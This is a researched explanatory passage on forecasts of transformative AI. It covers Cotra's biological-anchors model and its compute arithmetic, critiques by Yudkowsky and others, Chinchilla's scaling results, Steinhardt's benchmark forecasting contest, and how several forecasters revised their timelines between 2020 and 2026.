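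She tested the genome anchor on the smaller problem of training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, her formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. That cost could explain why nobody had trained such a model. If the genome set the number of parameters, training would cost only two or three million dollars, and it would be much harder to explain why no such model existed.

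The report's strongest claim is that the computation in the evolution anchor has about a 90% chance of being enough. Cotra pointed out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, had used less computation than all the world's animal brains perform in one second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than a primitive jellyfish. This is good evidence that engineers can do better than evolution on some tasks, but weaker evidence about tasks that no AI system could yet do.

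Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the work, and that nearly all the criticism she received was about them. Giving every anchor equal weight barely changed the median but considerably changed the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. The choice of weights therefore mattered a great deal for a funder concerned mainly with early arrival.

### From computation to a year

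Cotra expected three trends to bring these enormous totals within reach.

Better algorithms would reduce the computation required. Cotra drew on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed that the compute needed for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three years, because researchers could not work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a model that nobody had yet trained.

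Cotra also assumed that the price of computation, about a dollar per 10^17 FLOP in 2020, would halve every two and a half years.

Finally, she assumed that developers would spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, and that this spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of a leading country's annual output, then grow with the economy at 3% a year.

The table applies these assumptions to the medium-horizon anchor, which had the most weight. It starts from a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020, halves that requirement every two and a half years, and bases the spending limit on US GDP, which was about $21 trillion in 2020.

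| Year | Compute required (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Compute affordable (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2035 | 4.7 × 10^32 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10^30 |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10^31 | 1.0 × 10^20 | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10^31 |

In 2025 the requirement is about 19 million times what anyone could afford. By 2040 it is only 25 times what anyone could afford, and it becomes affordable at the end of 2044 or early in 2045. If the requirement halves every two years instead, it becomes affordable in about 2042, and if it halves every three years, in about 2047.

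This is the halfway point for one anchor. Cotra repeated the calculation for every level of compute in her combined distribution, and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more compute than the evolution anchor. The model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) summarised the result as roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, and said this had been close to her overall view at the time.

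### What Cotra knew about GPT-3

Cotra's 2050 median came after GPT-3, so GPT-3's release does not explain why she moved it ten years earlier in 2022. She did most of the work on the report between about May 2019, three months after GPT-2, and July 2020, about a month after GPT-3. She posted it that September after an internal review.

The part of the report that sets the compute requirements is dated July 2020 and discusses GPT-3 several times. Cotra noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading, or about 100 human lifetimes, and that it was still much less useful than a person for almost any job involving language. She took this as evidence against the lifetime anchor. She called its in-context learning impressive, but thought a person could do the same tasks in under a minute from the description alone. As far as she could tell, GPT-3 had not yet done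 anything that would require a typical person to learn something new.

The report used GPT-3 mainly as evidence that models needed vast amounts of data and still learned poorly. Its framework already assumed that models would keep improving as they grew, so a larger model that followed the existing trend gave Cotra little reason to shorten her forecast. She had also seen the scaling laws before publication, so GPT-3 would have surprised her less than most people.

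Cotra had little time to think about GPT-3, however. In the note accompanying her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she wrote that most of the text dated from before July, that she had not fully incorporated later feedback, and that her numbers were still very much in flux. Her forecast therefore reflected the GPT-3 paper but hardly any experience with using the model.

In a December 2020 forum post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden projected how the test scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper would rise as the loss fell. GPT-3's scores were roughly in line with the trend from the smaller models. He estimated that nearly perfect scores would take at least a thousand times more compute, and more likely 100,000 to a million times more, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2020 prices. He expected better hardware and algorithms to reduce that cost greatly.

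In Cotra's terms, Finnveden's more likely range is about 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, between the medians of her lifetime and short-horizon anchors. But he was forecasting test scores, and he thought models at that level could automate a good deal of routine text work but probably not most of the economy. He could use GPT-3's results to estimate how much compute a model would need to do well on the tests, but he still had to judge how much such a model could change the world.

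### How Open Philanthropy used the forecast

Cotra told Filan that the most important question for the decisions of her employer, Open Philanthropy, was whether there was a convincing case that transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk and could be more specific about how to spend it, since it could make good guesses about which institutions would build the technology and what methods they would use.

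The report supported that case, but Cotra said Open Philanthropy had already been betting on it provisionally. Open Philanthropy would have changed its priorities more if the report had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years. It would then have favoured slower projects, such as working with high school students or influencing political parties, and said less about AI in particular.

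Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2016 because it saw a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Four years later, its most detailed study put the chance at 15%. The earlier commitment, made on similar odds, is direct evidence that the 2020 forecast did not cause a change of course, though a more convincing argument for the same priority may have made larger grants easier to defend.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, who headed the largest funder, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and had in mind systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He called Cotra's report the most informative forecast he knew of. His median was ten years later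 than hers, although he was writing a year after GPT-3 came out.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found but thought the method useful for setting rough limits. On this view, the evolution anchor matters most as an outer limit. If that much computation would very probably be enough, and anchors requiring less computation come within reach this century, it is hard to justify confidence that transformative AI is centuries away. The argument is much less useful for choosing between 2035 and 2055.

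### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the method could not do even that. In December 2021 he published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, written mostly as an imagined dialogue between himself, earlier forecasters and a representative of Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky began with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 had compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Hardware reached Moravec's target in about 2008, as he had predicted, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain's computing power cannot be used to estimate how much an AI would need. He argued that brains and neural networks work by different methods, and that there is no reason to expect those methods to be equally efficient. He considered the comparison no more useful than comparing their power consumption in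 watts. He thought the evolution anchor was even worse, because natural selection and engineers search for designs in such different ways.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that algorithms would improve at a steady rate. AI methods had changed abruptly before, from hand-written rules to game-tree search to deep learning, and another change could suddenly and sharply reduce the computation needed for human-level AI. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would have 30 years to find better ones. He therefore expected human-level AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did, although he declined to give a probability distribution. He added that forecasters seem to place human-level AI about 30 years away no matter when they write, as Cotra had.

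Cotra's method corrects one of Moravec's mistakes. Moravec had compared the brain with the computer needed to run a finished AI, and left out the computation needed to train it, which raises the requirement enormously. Paul Christiano had also compared natural and human designs directly, such as leaves and solar panels, and usually found gaps of a few orders of magnitude: one to three for energy use and three to five for the cost of making something. If AI follows the same pattern, the brain is a crude but informative guide. Whether AI does follow it is the main point in dispute, and these comparisons cannot settle it.

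Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both MIRI and Open Philanthropy, replied to the argument about new methods. He thought researchers mostly find better algorithms once they have enough computing power to experiment, so growth in compute is also a reasonable guide to when new ideas will arrive. Open Philanthropy's supporters could add that an unforeseen change of method might cause delay, if deep learning stalled and its replacement took decades to find. Yudkowsky had considered this answer and still thought new methods were more likely to speed things up.

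His remark about the 30-year gap is less convincing. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and found an average gap closer to 25 years. Any set of forecasts has an average gap, and being near it doesn't show that Cotra chose her inputs to produce that result.

So far, Yudkowsky's view of the date has held up better than his reason for it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had followed the dispute, reviewed it in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. By then, few people who expected existing methods to succeed were still forecasting the 2050s. But no new method had replaced deep learning, and progress had come largely from the growth in computation that Cotra had described. Alexander considered the arrival, around 2024, of models that reason at length before answering a real but fairly small departure from the earlier trend.

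### Where the arithmetic went wrong

If Cotra described the process correctly, one possible reason her date now looks late is that the 2020 model left out AI's ability to speed up its own development. Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, added this in 2023. In his model, AI systems gradually take over more of the design of chips and algorithms, so compute requirements fall faster. According to Astral Codex Ten, this brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

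Even 2043 came to look late, and by Alexander's account AI had barely begun to improve itself, so this feedback could not explain the gap. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. The most important input was the growth of effective compute, which is the physical compute used in the largest training runs multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data gave 10.7-fold.

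The table breaks this down. The 2.8 is not in Alexander's account but follows from dividing 3.6 by 1.3.

| Growth factor per year | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. The forecasts for spending and for the price of computation were fairly accurate, even though billion-dollar training runs seemed implausible in 2020. Most of the remaining error arose because companies have extended their training runs, and both forecasters ignored the length of runs.

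The forecast depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Cotra's medium-horizon median is about 10^11 times the compute used for GPT-3. By a rough calculation starting from 2020, compute would reach that level around 2040 if it grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, or around 2031 at a factor of 10.7. Cotra's own inputs gave a date later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow to a factor of roughly 2.5 a year after 2025. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model and got AGI in 2030.

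Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study, then reduced that estimate. Even the study's unadjusted figure, a halving every 16 months, is an improvement of only 1.7 times a year. The study measured progress on a task that was already easy by 2019. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do, where more of the obvious improvements remain. The choice of benchmark contributed more to her underestimate than her caution did.

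Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. In February 2022, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* observed that she had spent most of her effort on the compute requirements and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. nostalgebraist complained that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, although his main objection was that the whole model depended on computation continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

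That criticism matters most for the early years. Astral Codex Ten calculated that the 2020 model put the chance of arrival by 2030 below 10%. If Cotra had treated the rate of algorithmic progress as uncertain, the model would have included faster rates, which would have raised the chance of early arrival even with the same central estimate.

The audit tests how quickly effective compute has grown, but it can't test how much compute a transformative model needs, because nobody has built one. Alexander argued that the choice of anchor matters little, since the high-compute and low-compute anchors roughly cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same median. That is true of the median, but it is no evidence that the medium-horizon anchor is right. He found it reassuring that the corrected date of 2030 matched what other forecasters were saying in 2026, but those forecasters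 had seen the same rapid progress, so their agreement is weak support.

His case for ruling out the short-horizon anchor is also doubtful. He reasoned that AI systems can already handle tasks that take people seconds, and increasingly ones that take hours, without having transformed the world. But Cotra's horizon length is how long a model works before it gets feedback in training, which may be much shorter than the time people need for the tasks it can do afterward. And if physical compute has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of 2026 use roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of the short-horizon median. The short-horizon anchor could still be correct, and if effective compute grows at the rate Epoch AI measured, it implies that transformative AI will arrive several years sooner than under the medium-horizon anchor.

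## Results that moved other forecasters, 2020 to mid-2022

Forecasters who had been less sure than Cotra that larger models would keep improving had more to learn from GPT-3, and at least one moved his median forecast about two decades earlier in 2020. Others hardly changed their forecasts until 2022, when Google and DeepMind published results from a new group of models.

### After GPT-3

In August 2020, users of the forum LessWrong posted their probability distributions for when human-level AGI would arrive in *Forecasting thread: AI timelines* (2020). Each used their own definition of AGI. One required it to make no "silly" mistakes, while another borrowed the criteria of the forecasting site Metaculus. According to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, several participants saw a real chance of reaching AGI just by scaling up GPT-3.

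Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, predicted AGI so early that someone else in the thread suggested using his date as the "earliest plausible AGI". He argued that if another five orders of magnitude of compute were enough for transformative AI, developers would probably build it within about five years. That implies tenfold growth a year, which is close to what Epoch AI later measured, but only if better algorithms are counted along with physical compute.

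Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts, collected in Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), show how far he had moved. In early 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, from which Lifland infers a median of about 2050. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return", after which people can no longer do much to prevent an AI catastrophe, would come by 2030. That point could come before AGI.

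Most of this change seems to have happened by August. A year after the LessWrong thread, Kokotajlo wrote that his median had moved slightly earlier, to 2030, so it can't have been much later than 2030 when he first posted. Cotra did not post her report until September 2020, so it is an unlikely cause unless he had seen a draft. GPT-3 came out at the right time, but the reason he gave in the thread was the amount of compute developers could soon afford.

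Kokotajlo also used Cotra's model. He recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing the inputs he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition must come first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. His main disagreement with Cotra was over how much compute a transformative model would need, which GPT-3's results could not settle.

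In August 2021, when his median forecast for AGI was 2029, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* later judged it remarkably accurate, despite some timing errors. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. This record is a reason to take his judgement seriously, but it covers only events before AGI, so it can't confirm his date.

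### Chinchilla's correction to the scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. By 2022, most developers of large language models were following OpenAI's approach, making models bigger while training them on about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, showed that this approach wasted much of the compute. It found that developers should increase parameters and data equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold.

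Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes a model's parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the loss falls further as the steps get smaller. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and measured the loss along the way. But a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so these measurements overstated the loss that short runs could reach. This affected small compute budgets most, because their runs were the shortest. Small budgets therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and the best amount of data seemed to grow only slowly as budgets rose. Many of the models in the earlier study were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

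Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found which gave the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and found the size at which the loss was lowest.
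- They fitted a formula to all the final losses, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants.

The three methods estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the third method from partly reconstructed data, disputed the confidence intervals. The main conclusion doesn't depend on those intervals, because Hoffmann and colleagues also tested it by training a large model, Chinchilla. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and two other larger models on a wide range of tests.

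Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb. The third and fourth rows of the table below apply that rule to GPT-3, with training compute calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 5.8 × 10^23 |
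| Best model for GPT-3's compute | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Model of GPT-3's size with enough data | 175 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |

OpenAI could have made better use of GPT-3's compute by training a model less than a third the size on more than three times as much text. Training a model of GPT-3's size properly would have taken nearly 12 times the compute.

Chinchilla's effect on a timeline depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Cotra had fixed the size of a transformative model at about 3 × 10^14 parameters, based on a comparison with the brain. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, such a model would need 6 × 10^15 data points, about nine times her estimate. At the growth rates she expected for the 2040s, needing nine times as much compute would delay her medium-horizon date by about four years. This is a large extrapolation, since the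 model would be over 4,000 times larger than Chinchilla and many of Cotra's data points would be long tasks instead of tokens.

Forecasters predicting when a model would reach a given score had reason to move their dates earlier after Chinchilla. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher than Gopher with no extra compute. The gain is hard to extrapolate, however, because it came from correcting a mistake, which developers can do only once. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that further scaling would depend on larger collections of good text, so a shortage of data could cancel some of the benefit.

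Smaller models are cheaper to run as well as to fine-tune, which matters for a forecast about economic effects. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use now often train small models on far more data than that, because the money saved on running the model makes up for the cost of the extra training.

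### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Chinchilla's MMLU score was also one of two results that surprised the forecasters in a contest on the speed of AI progress organised by Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had been one of Karnofsky's three main advisers on the 2016 forecast. He later said that Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, had paid for the contest.

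The contest opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy, and accepted entries until the end of September. Between 60 and 70 people took part. For each of four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), they gave a probability distribution for the best score any system would have achieved by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In July 2022, *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

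| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving mathematics competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | Answering exam questions, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

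Google's Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50%. Google made it by further training its language model PaLM on mathematical text, about 26 billion tokens according to Steinhardt (2023), *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*.

MATH and MMLU mattered most for timelines because they tested abilities that sceptics doubted language models would gain from scaling. MATH problems take several steps of reasoning and are not multiple choice. MMLU covers specialised knowledge in dozens of subjects. Better video recognition would have been much weaker evidence of whether AI could do scientific or professional work.

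MATH had also looked exceptionally hard. Someone told Steinhardt's group, which had helped create it, that it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond existing models. The newsletter Import AI (2021) called it "unbeatable" in a headline. Steinhardt thought most people would score below 50% on it.

The contest changed Steinhardt's expectations twice. In August 2021 the forecasters surprised him by predicting a score of 52% on MATH by 2025, and he wrote that he now expected more progress over the next four years than before. Minerva then almost reached that score three years early, with 50.3%. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a separate forecast, which gave a roughly 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

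One reason not to read too much into the first year's results is that Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If Minerva had come out a day later, the best score on MATH at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Progress would still have been far ahead of the forecast for 2025.

The forecasters may also have had little reason to try hard. The prize money was about $80 per person for each benchmark. Hypermind's software prevented them from spreading their probabilities as widely as some wanted, which may explain their error on MMLU but probably not their error on MATH. Samotsvety's forecasters were paid better and had no such restriction, and the MATH result still surprised them.

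Owain Evans, another AI researcher, commented that everyone should have been less certain in the first place. When the contest opened, researchers had tried few models on MATH, and had not yet asked them to write out their reasoning or taken the most common answer from many attempts. He pointed to LAMBADA, a test used in the GPT-3 paper, where the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release.

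Forecasters had not always underestimated AI progress. In a review of AI questions it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, Open Philanthropy (2023) cited a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. In Steinhardt's contest, progress on resisting altered images was slower than predicted. He found this worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety.

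Later results showed that the jump on MATH was not a one-off. Steinhardt registered forecasts in July 2022, and both MATH and MMLU scores in 2023 were well within the range he gave. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus users to predict the record at the start of 2025. When that date came, the record was 94.8%.

### The revisions of 2022

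Eli Lifland, a forecaster and member of Samotsvety, said he changed his timeline because of the contest. He had entered it and underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* (Lifland, July 2022), he moved his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050. He also raised his probability that it would arrive by 2036 from more than 10%, an estimate he had shared with Karnofsky, to about 20%. For a funder concerned with early arrival, this increase matters more than the ten-year shift in the median.

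Lifland had started from Cotra's report and then shifted his forecast to later dates, partly because he thought shortages of data might slow progress. The MATH result made him trust those doubts less. He blamed his error partly on failing to foresee how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. GPT-3 thus affected his forecast two years after its release, through the research it had encouraged. He also cited Kokotajlo's work as a reason for the change, so the two men's revisions are not fully independent.

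He admitted that he had no good way to turn a benchmark score into a date for transformative AI. Instead, he adjusted his forecast according to how surprised he felt, a method he called "very brittle". He remained somewhat sceptical that scaling up models like GPT-3 would lead to AGI.

Matthew Barnett, who had written the Metaculus question on MATH, changed his mind later. In April 2022 he offered to bet against people with short timelines. In December, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, Barnett (2022), in *Updating my AI timelines*, gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, which he defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year. He thought 2035 or so the single likeliest date. His post listed these reasons, in order of importance:

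- Using language models, including ChatGPT, had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were not an especially serious obstacle for them.
- He had built a forecasting model, and its median was 2037.
- He had thought more about how AI could speed up its own development.
- He had underestimated the returns to scaling, and how quickly companies might spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training.
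- Almost everyone else was shortening their timelines.

He also now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years, rather than the 20 he had once imagined. This change shortened his timeline independently of his views on what AI could do.

In the comments, Barnett explained that ChatGPT had mainly shown him how much he had underrated GPT-3. He had tried GPT-3 before, but he was never good at writing prompts, and its replies often seemed incoherent to him. nostalgebraist had pointed out in 2021 that poor results from prompting might hide what a model could do, and this happened to Barnett. He fully appreciated GPT-3 only after OpenAI released a version that was easier to use, which was too late for his revision to influence the grants of 2020 to 2022.

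The table lists the medians by date and by the event each forecaster predicted. In Lifland's record, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2020 | Human-level machine intelligence | about 2050 (inferred) |
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 | Point of no return | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | AGI | 2029 |
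| Kokotajlo | December 2022 | AGI | 2027 |
| Lifland | 2021 | Transformative AI | about 2060 |
| Lifland | July 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Barnett | December 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2047 |

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was early 2035. Kokotajlo's median was back near the one he gave in late 2020, while Lifland's was 15 years earlier than it had been in July 2022.

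Metaculus users shortened their AGI forecasts after GPT-3 and again after the models of 2022. The site combines its members' forecasts, giving more weight to those with better records. Its easier AGI question asks when one system will be able to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. A harder version includes answering expert-level questions and assembling a Lego set. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the forecast for the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years. Alexander thought users had overreacted to GPT-3, then reversed themselves for almost no reason. The forecast dropped steeply again around April 2022, and during that year the forecasts for the two questions reached the late 2020s or early 2030s. Most users who explained the drop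 pointed to PaLM, which Google announced in April, and some to Gato, a DeepMind system from May that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. One wrote that GPT-3 had made continued scaling plausible and that the new results confirmed it.

Kokotajlo cautioned about inferring causes from such dates. He wrote that people often revise a forecast because they have thought harder about the arguments, but that a striking new result prompts them to do so. He said this was largely true of him in 2022, when he had returned to the Metaculus question after a long gap and had also started work at OpenAI. PaLM may therefore have determined when many people revised their forecasts without providing much of the evidence for the revisions.

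People who change their minds are also more likely to write about it. Surveys of AI researchers, which don't have this bias, found much less change. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, after PaLM and Chinchilla, the median had moved only to the 2050s. Many respondents may not have been following the results closely. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Alexander's panel judged that it had reached that standard in 2019.

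## Cotra's August 2022 revision from 2050 to 2040

Ajeya Cotra published her revision in early August 2022, a month after Lifland's and four months before Barnett's. She moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, so her revision is the most likely to have affected a large budget.

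Cotra described her two-year update as a catalogue of fairly gradual changes in her thinking. She was not reacting to a particular event, but said it seemed a good time to take stock, partly because a couple of people had asked about her views. Some of the change may therefore have come in 2020 or 2021, well before she published the post.

### The old and new probabilities

The table gives the year by which Cotra thought each probability of transformative AI would be reached.

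| Probability of arrival | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Cotra's probability that transformative AI (TAI) would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She used that year because Karnofsky had used it in his 2016 forecast. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the revision on 3 August in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader asked him to add the 15% chance of TAI by 2030 to the title so that people wouldn't think they were safe until 2040.

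Cotra also expressed the change in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Her odds of arrival by 2036 roughly tripled, from 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to 0.54 (0.35/0.65), and her odds of arrival by 2050 rose from 1 to 1.5. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds should triple when they learn something that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Cotra interpreted her revision this way, but she counted the results of thinking longer as well as new observations, so the tripling can't be attributed to evidence from AI systems alone.

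Several commenters worked out what her figures implied for each period and found the pattern odd. The last column below gives the chance that transformative AI arrives during a period if it has not arrived earlier.

| Period | Probability | Average per year | Chance if not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5% | 1.25% | 6% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20% | 3.3% | 24% |
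| 2036 to 2040 | 15% | 3.75% | 23% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10% | 1% | 20% |

The yearly probability halves after 2026, then nearly triples after 2030. One commenter suggested moving the 10% point to 2027 or 2028, which would remove most of the dip. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 now looked a bit too high and was tempted to make that change, but said such intuitions could shift from day to day.

She defended the drop after 2040 by arguing that spending on training was rising quickly because it had started low, and that each year's increase gave developers another chance to reach transformative AI. If they had not succeeded by the 2040s or 2050s, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that amount. The commenter accepted this but replied that the timing of the slowdown was uncertain, and that allowing for dates other than 2040 would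 smooth out the drop.

The commenter had the better argument. In Cotra's 2020 model, spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, and effective compute then doubles about a third less often. Her yearly probability falls by much more, almost three quarters. But she had warned that her numbers were rough and volatile, and a smoother curve could keep the same median and the same 35% probability by 2036.

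### What changed her mind

Cotra listed her reasons for a shorter timeline roughly in order of importance. Readers can tell from her explanations which reasons came from new evidence and which came from further thought, although she didn't group them that way.

| Reason, in her order | Kind |
|---|---|
| AI might transform the world by automating AI research alone | Further thought |
| Such AI might not need training on long tasks | Further thought |
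| A much larger language model might be enough | Further thought |
| Spending and research can speed each other up | Further thought |
| Larger models had kept improving | New evidence |
| Some test scores had risen faster than forecasters expected | New evidence |
| Computation in 2020 was cheaper than she had assumed | Correction of an input |

In 2020 Cotra had imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything remote workers can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough. AI could then improve AI many times faster, and the improved systems could automate the rest of science.

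This was a change in her view of what AI would need to do. She still had in mind the tenfold increase in growth she described in *Forecasting transformative AI*, and her new argument brings that forward too. Suppose human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. With AI that makes their field progress ten times faster, they would need only one. To use invented dates, if AI could automate AI research in 2035, an AI scientist would follow in 2036 instead of 2045. Someone who didn't consider the 2035 system transformative would therefore still move their forecast forward by nine years instead of ten.

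Cotra expected that automating one field would take a smaller model than automating every field. AI research also seemed unusually easy to automate. Developers could train models on public code, companies' private code and recordings of programmers' keystrokes. A system could also search through many small changes to a network's design or training method and test which ones helped.

One commenter doubted that faster researchers would speed up AI progress so much, because large experiments also need a great deal of computation. The recent records on MATH and MMLU, two tests in Steinhardt's contest, had come from fairly simple techniques and enormous amounts of compute. If a project's time is split evenly between people's work and waiting for computers, making the people ten times faster makes the project only 1.8 times faster. Cotra's argument works only if AI also reduces the need for experiments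 or greatly reduces the computation each one requires.

Another commenter accepted that AI might find many small improvements to existing methods but doubted that these would add up to an AI scientist, which might need a new way of learning. Someone else thought that the ability to automate AI development sounded like the "deep core of intelligence" that Cotra had said she didn't expect anyone to discover suddenly. She replied that coding models already automated small parts of a researcher's work and would gradually take over more difficult parts. She thought this might happen quickly, but she didn't expect long stagnation followed by a single breakthrough.

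### Shorter training tasks

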